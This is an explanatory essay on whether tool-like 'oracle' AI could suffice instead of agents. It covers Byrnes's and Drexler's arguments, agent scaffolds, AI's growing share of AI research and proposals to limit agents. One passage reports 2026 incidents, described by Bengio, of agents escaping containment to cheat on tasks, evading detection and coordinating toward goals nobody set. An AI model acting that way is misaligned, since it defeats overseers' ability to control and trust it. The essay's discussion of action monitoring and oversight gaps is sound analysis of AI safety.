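Byrnes replied to Gwern in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He assumed that researchers had already found a way to make a capable oracle that gives honest, non-manipulative answers, and asked whether competition would make it pointless. He thought that society would eventually have to agree not to build some more powerful and less safe kind of AI, whatever safe kind it had. Three of his arguments explain why oracles might be a good place to stop:

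- **Bootstrapping through people.** If an oracle isn't capable enough, its developers can ask how to build a better one and make the changes themselves. They can also ask how to design a safe agent.
- **A clear rule.** Under the rule Byrnes proposed, an AGI could do nothing but display pixels on a screen, and outside auditors might be able to check this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad abilities like a person's.) It would be much harder to check a rule that permits only agents with a sufficiently small impact.
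- **A technical barrier.** A rogue employee could turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one by deleting the code that makes it ask for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though Byrnes said it was hard to tell how much, or whether there would be any barrier at all.

One commenter objected that people could remain formally in charge but make little difference in practice. A company that had gained from each AI upgrade would also insist that the next one was still "narrow" AI, which the rule allows, and nobody has a clear test for where narrow AI ends. Another commenter thought that unrestricted agents would essentially always outperform a person working with an oracle, so an agreement to stop at oracles wouldn't last.

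Byrnes replied that he was arguing only that one of the two agreements was easier to reach than the other. He accepted that this wouldn't matter if both were impossible. In 2022 he added a note that the post contains errors and certainly doesn't reflect his current thinking. The note doesn't identify the errors, so readers have to judge the arguments without his endorsement.

### Drexler's AI services

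In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned a different assumption, that rapid progress requires an agent that rewrites itself. He argued that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do all the others, so the improvement can happen across a collection of separate services.

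A translation service, for example, receives a text, returns another text and stops. It may need to know a lot about history, engineering and psychology, but it doesn't need machinery for designing translation systems. Its developers can train the next version elsewhere, using far more computation and the experience of every copy in use. Each released version stays fixed, so they can test it thoroughly. Drexler thought putting the research machinery inside the translator would be harder and bring no advantage.

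He also thought that competition would affect some decisions more than others. Companies and armies may hand split-second decisions to machines because speed matters. In strategic decisions, the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people have time to evaluate advice, so they have less reason to give up control.

Drexler's model includes services that build agents for particular tasks, and he acknowledged that people could use such services to build dangerous agents. He also warned that competition might favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. But the model shows that an oracle can stay fixed while the technology around it improves very quickly.

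### From answering to acting

Within a few years of coming into wide use, chat assistants gained the ability to act. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes this change inside the company. Starting in 2023, employees asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and copied them into their own files. Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming agent, as a research preview in February 2025. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

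The tasks that agents could complete also became longer. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, or 180 times as long.

Turning a model that answers questions into an agent takes surprisingly little extra software. A basic scaffold does four things:

1. It sends the model a goal and a record of everything done so far, and asks for the next command.
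2. It runs the command.
3. It adds the result to the record.
4. It repeats these steps until the model answers that the goal is complete.

A programmer can write this in a few dozen lines. The model still only receives text and returns text, but the loop supplies memory and the power to act. What early models mostly lacked was reliability. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. So a moderate improvement in a model's answers can produce an enormous improvement in the agent built from them. (Companies now also train models directly on using tools to complete tasks, which a simple scaffold can't replace.)

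Byrnes's technical barrier is weaker if an oracle can answer "Which command should I run next?", because anyone who can connect it to a computer can then make it an agent. His rule about pixels has the same gap. It limits what the oracle does but not what reads the screen, so an auditor would also have to check the surrounding software. The barrier would be stronger for an oracle limited to battery chemistry, since it couldn't write the commands.

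### What agents do that oracles can't

An agent is most useful when the steps are quick and each depends on the result of the last. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. An oracle could have suggested the same tests, but somebody would have had to run each one and report the result.

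Agents also do work that people would never get around to. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years.

The best evidence about the value of letting an AI act is the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produced. The amount per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, even though chatbots were available toward the end. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

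This pattern fits Gwern's economic argument, but the models also became much better at programming in the same period, so some of the rise would probably have happened with a chatbot. Anthropic also sells the product it is measuring, and it acknowledges that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

The ability to act has also caused serious problems. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. An oracle without a scaffold couldn't have taken any of these actions, although it could have recommended them to a person.

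### Three meanings of "without self-improvement"

The feasibility claim is that an oracle could be useful without recursive self-improvement. This could mean at least three things, and the evidence differs for each.

| Meaning | What would make it false | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle doesn't rewrite itself | It changes its own weights or software | True of ordinary released models |
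| Nobody uses the oracle to design its successor | Developers ask it to help with AI research | False at leading AI companies |
| Society doesn't need a self-improving system | Fixed systems stop being good enough | Depends on the task |

Reasoning for longer about one question may give a model a better answer, but it leaves the model unchanged for the next question. *递归自我改进* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese-language survey of self-improvement research, distinguishes this from self-improvement and requires that an improvement carry over to later tasks.

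Some experimental systems now meet that requirement in part. The survey describes one, AIDE², that ran for eight days and found seven improvements to the software around its model. Another, ELITE, raised a score on a programming test from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model. In a third experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights directly. Its score on new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight rounds, while smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves.

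These results show that self-rewriting is possible on a small scale, but they give an oracle's developers little reason to depend on it. In one analysis the survey cites, checking whether changes had helped accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost. A developer can avoid the problem by releasing a fixed model and training its replacement separately, as in Drexler's translation example. The mathematical proofs and deciphered letters of 2026 didn't require a model to rewrite its own weights while it worked.

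### How much AI research AI does

By contrast, AI agents already help design their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. People worked with AI on more than 90% of the research, but AI wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

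Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. Its share was above 80% in May, and Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* that it had passed 90% by the time of an amended share-sale filing in November. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments.

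Even if AI does a large share of the work, progress may not be faster, because AI might be doing the easy parts. Eight times as much code doesn't imply eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. A researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, used economic models to estimate the effect (Kwa, 2026). If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, each model implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

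According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

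The main measurement, a combined score from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies'.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the contributions simply add, a doubling would include an extra 0.8 from AI and 0.2 from everything else, so without AI the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

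Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to show that AI companies use their models to build the next ones, and this probably speeds them up considerably.

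### People still choose the direction

None of this is recursive self-improvement in the strictest sense, a term that the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (30 November 2026) reserves for a process that needs no human intervention. The primer reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

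In one Anthropic study, people chose only the problem and the scoring method, and AI agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which also matters to an oracle's users. Researchers scored progress as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so they were much better at raising the score than at finding a method people could use.

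Anthropic has also tested research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another model, which could see how things turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher did. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The researcher had made a poor choice in every case, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement in general.

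Research could speed up a lot even if people kept choosing its direction. If choosing it took 5% of researchers' time and AI did the rest instantly, research could go 20 times as fast. In practice, training runs and experiments take time too, and AISI notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

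Some models may also have reached their developers' own warning levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for self-improvement in November, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

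An oracle could have fixed weights, a strict cap on computation and no goal of changing itself, and still help people build a much more powerful successor. Byrnes counted this as an advantage, because people could use one oracle to help build a better one. But its answers could also help them build agents, and the oracle's own limits can't prevent this. A general programming oracle may be unable to distinguish code for a battery company from code for an AI laboratory. An oracle limited to questions about batteries would be far less useful for building agents.

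### Whether a fixed system would be good enough

Anthropic expects that even if all AI systems stopped improving tomorrow, the world would still change greatly as people found uses for existing models. It gives the example of Project Glasswing, its computer security project. In the first weeks, the model Mythos Preview found so many serious flaws in important software, more than 10,000, that fixing flaws became harder than finding them. Better models wouldn't have been much help until people caught up with the fixes.

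The engineer's needs are similar. If an oracle can help her design a cell that stores a fifth more energy, the cell will store that energy no matter what other systems can do. Her company might lose sales to a rival with a better adviser, but the oracle would still be just as useful for chemistry.

In computer security, an oracle that stays the same protects its user less as attackers improve. Suppose a defender's oracle finds 90 of the 100 flaws that attackers can find today. If the attackers' next system can find 1,000, the same oracle covers only 9% of them. People who use AI to trade against or fight each other face the same problem. They may need systems that keep improving, even if nobody would need them without the competition.

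An oracle that doesn't improve itself could still be widely useful, which is all the feasibility claim requires, but it couldn't reliably protect people from agents that keep improving. Society therefore needs self-improving systems largely because of competition from such agents.

### Proposals to stop at tool-like AI

The incidents of 2026 strengthened the old argument against building powerful agents. Bengio argued in September that the misbehaviour comes from how companies train their models, because imitating people and learning from rewards can both give a system goals. A larger model with more training searches more effectively for ways to achieve those goals, so he expects the misbehaviour to worsen unless developers change the principles of training. He calls for a different training framework and effective governance.

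Bengio's design, Scientist AI, doesn't require everyone to give up agents, because it would first be used as a check on what other systems do. That makes it easier to adopt, but oracles would still compete with agents.

Requiring a person to approve every action would slow agents down enough to remove much of their advantage. Anthropic uses software to screen each action its agents take, and in August it screened more than a billion. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would occupy about 17,000 people full time. The software blocked about one action in 47,000, so a human reviewer would approve tens of thousands of harmless actions for each one that needed stopping, and would probably stop paying attention. People could more realistically approve plans and leave the individual steps to software, although a plan may not reveal a harmful step.

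Governments would also have to decide which systems the rule covers. Someone asked Byrnes whether an assistant like Siri would still be an oracle if it could call an ambulance. He said it would be an agent, and that an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection. By that standard, a chat assistant that searches the web would not qualify as an oracle. A looser standard would be more popular, but companies could gradually stretch it by adding convenient features.

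Limiting access to computer chips might be easier to enforce. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that advanced chips come from only a few factories and that large data centres use a lot of electricity, so governments could track both. Strict limits could hold back the most capable systems without requiring anyone to inspect every programmer's code, but they would restrict oracles as well as agents. The commenter also warned that if chips kept getting better while the limits held AI back, anyone who later broke the limits could make a very large advance all at once.
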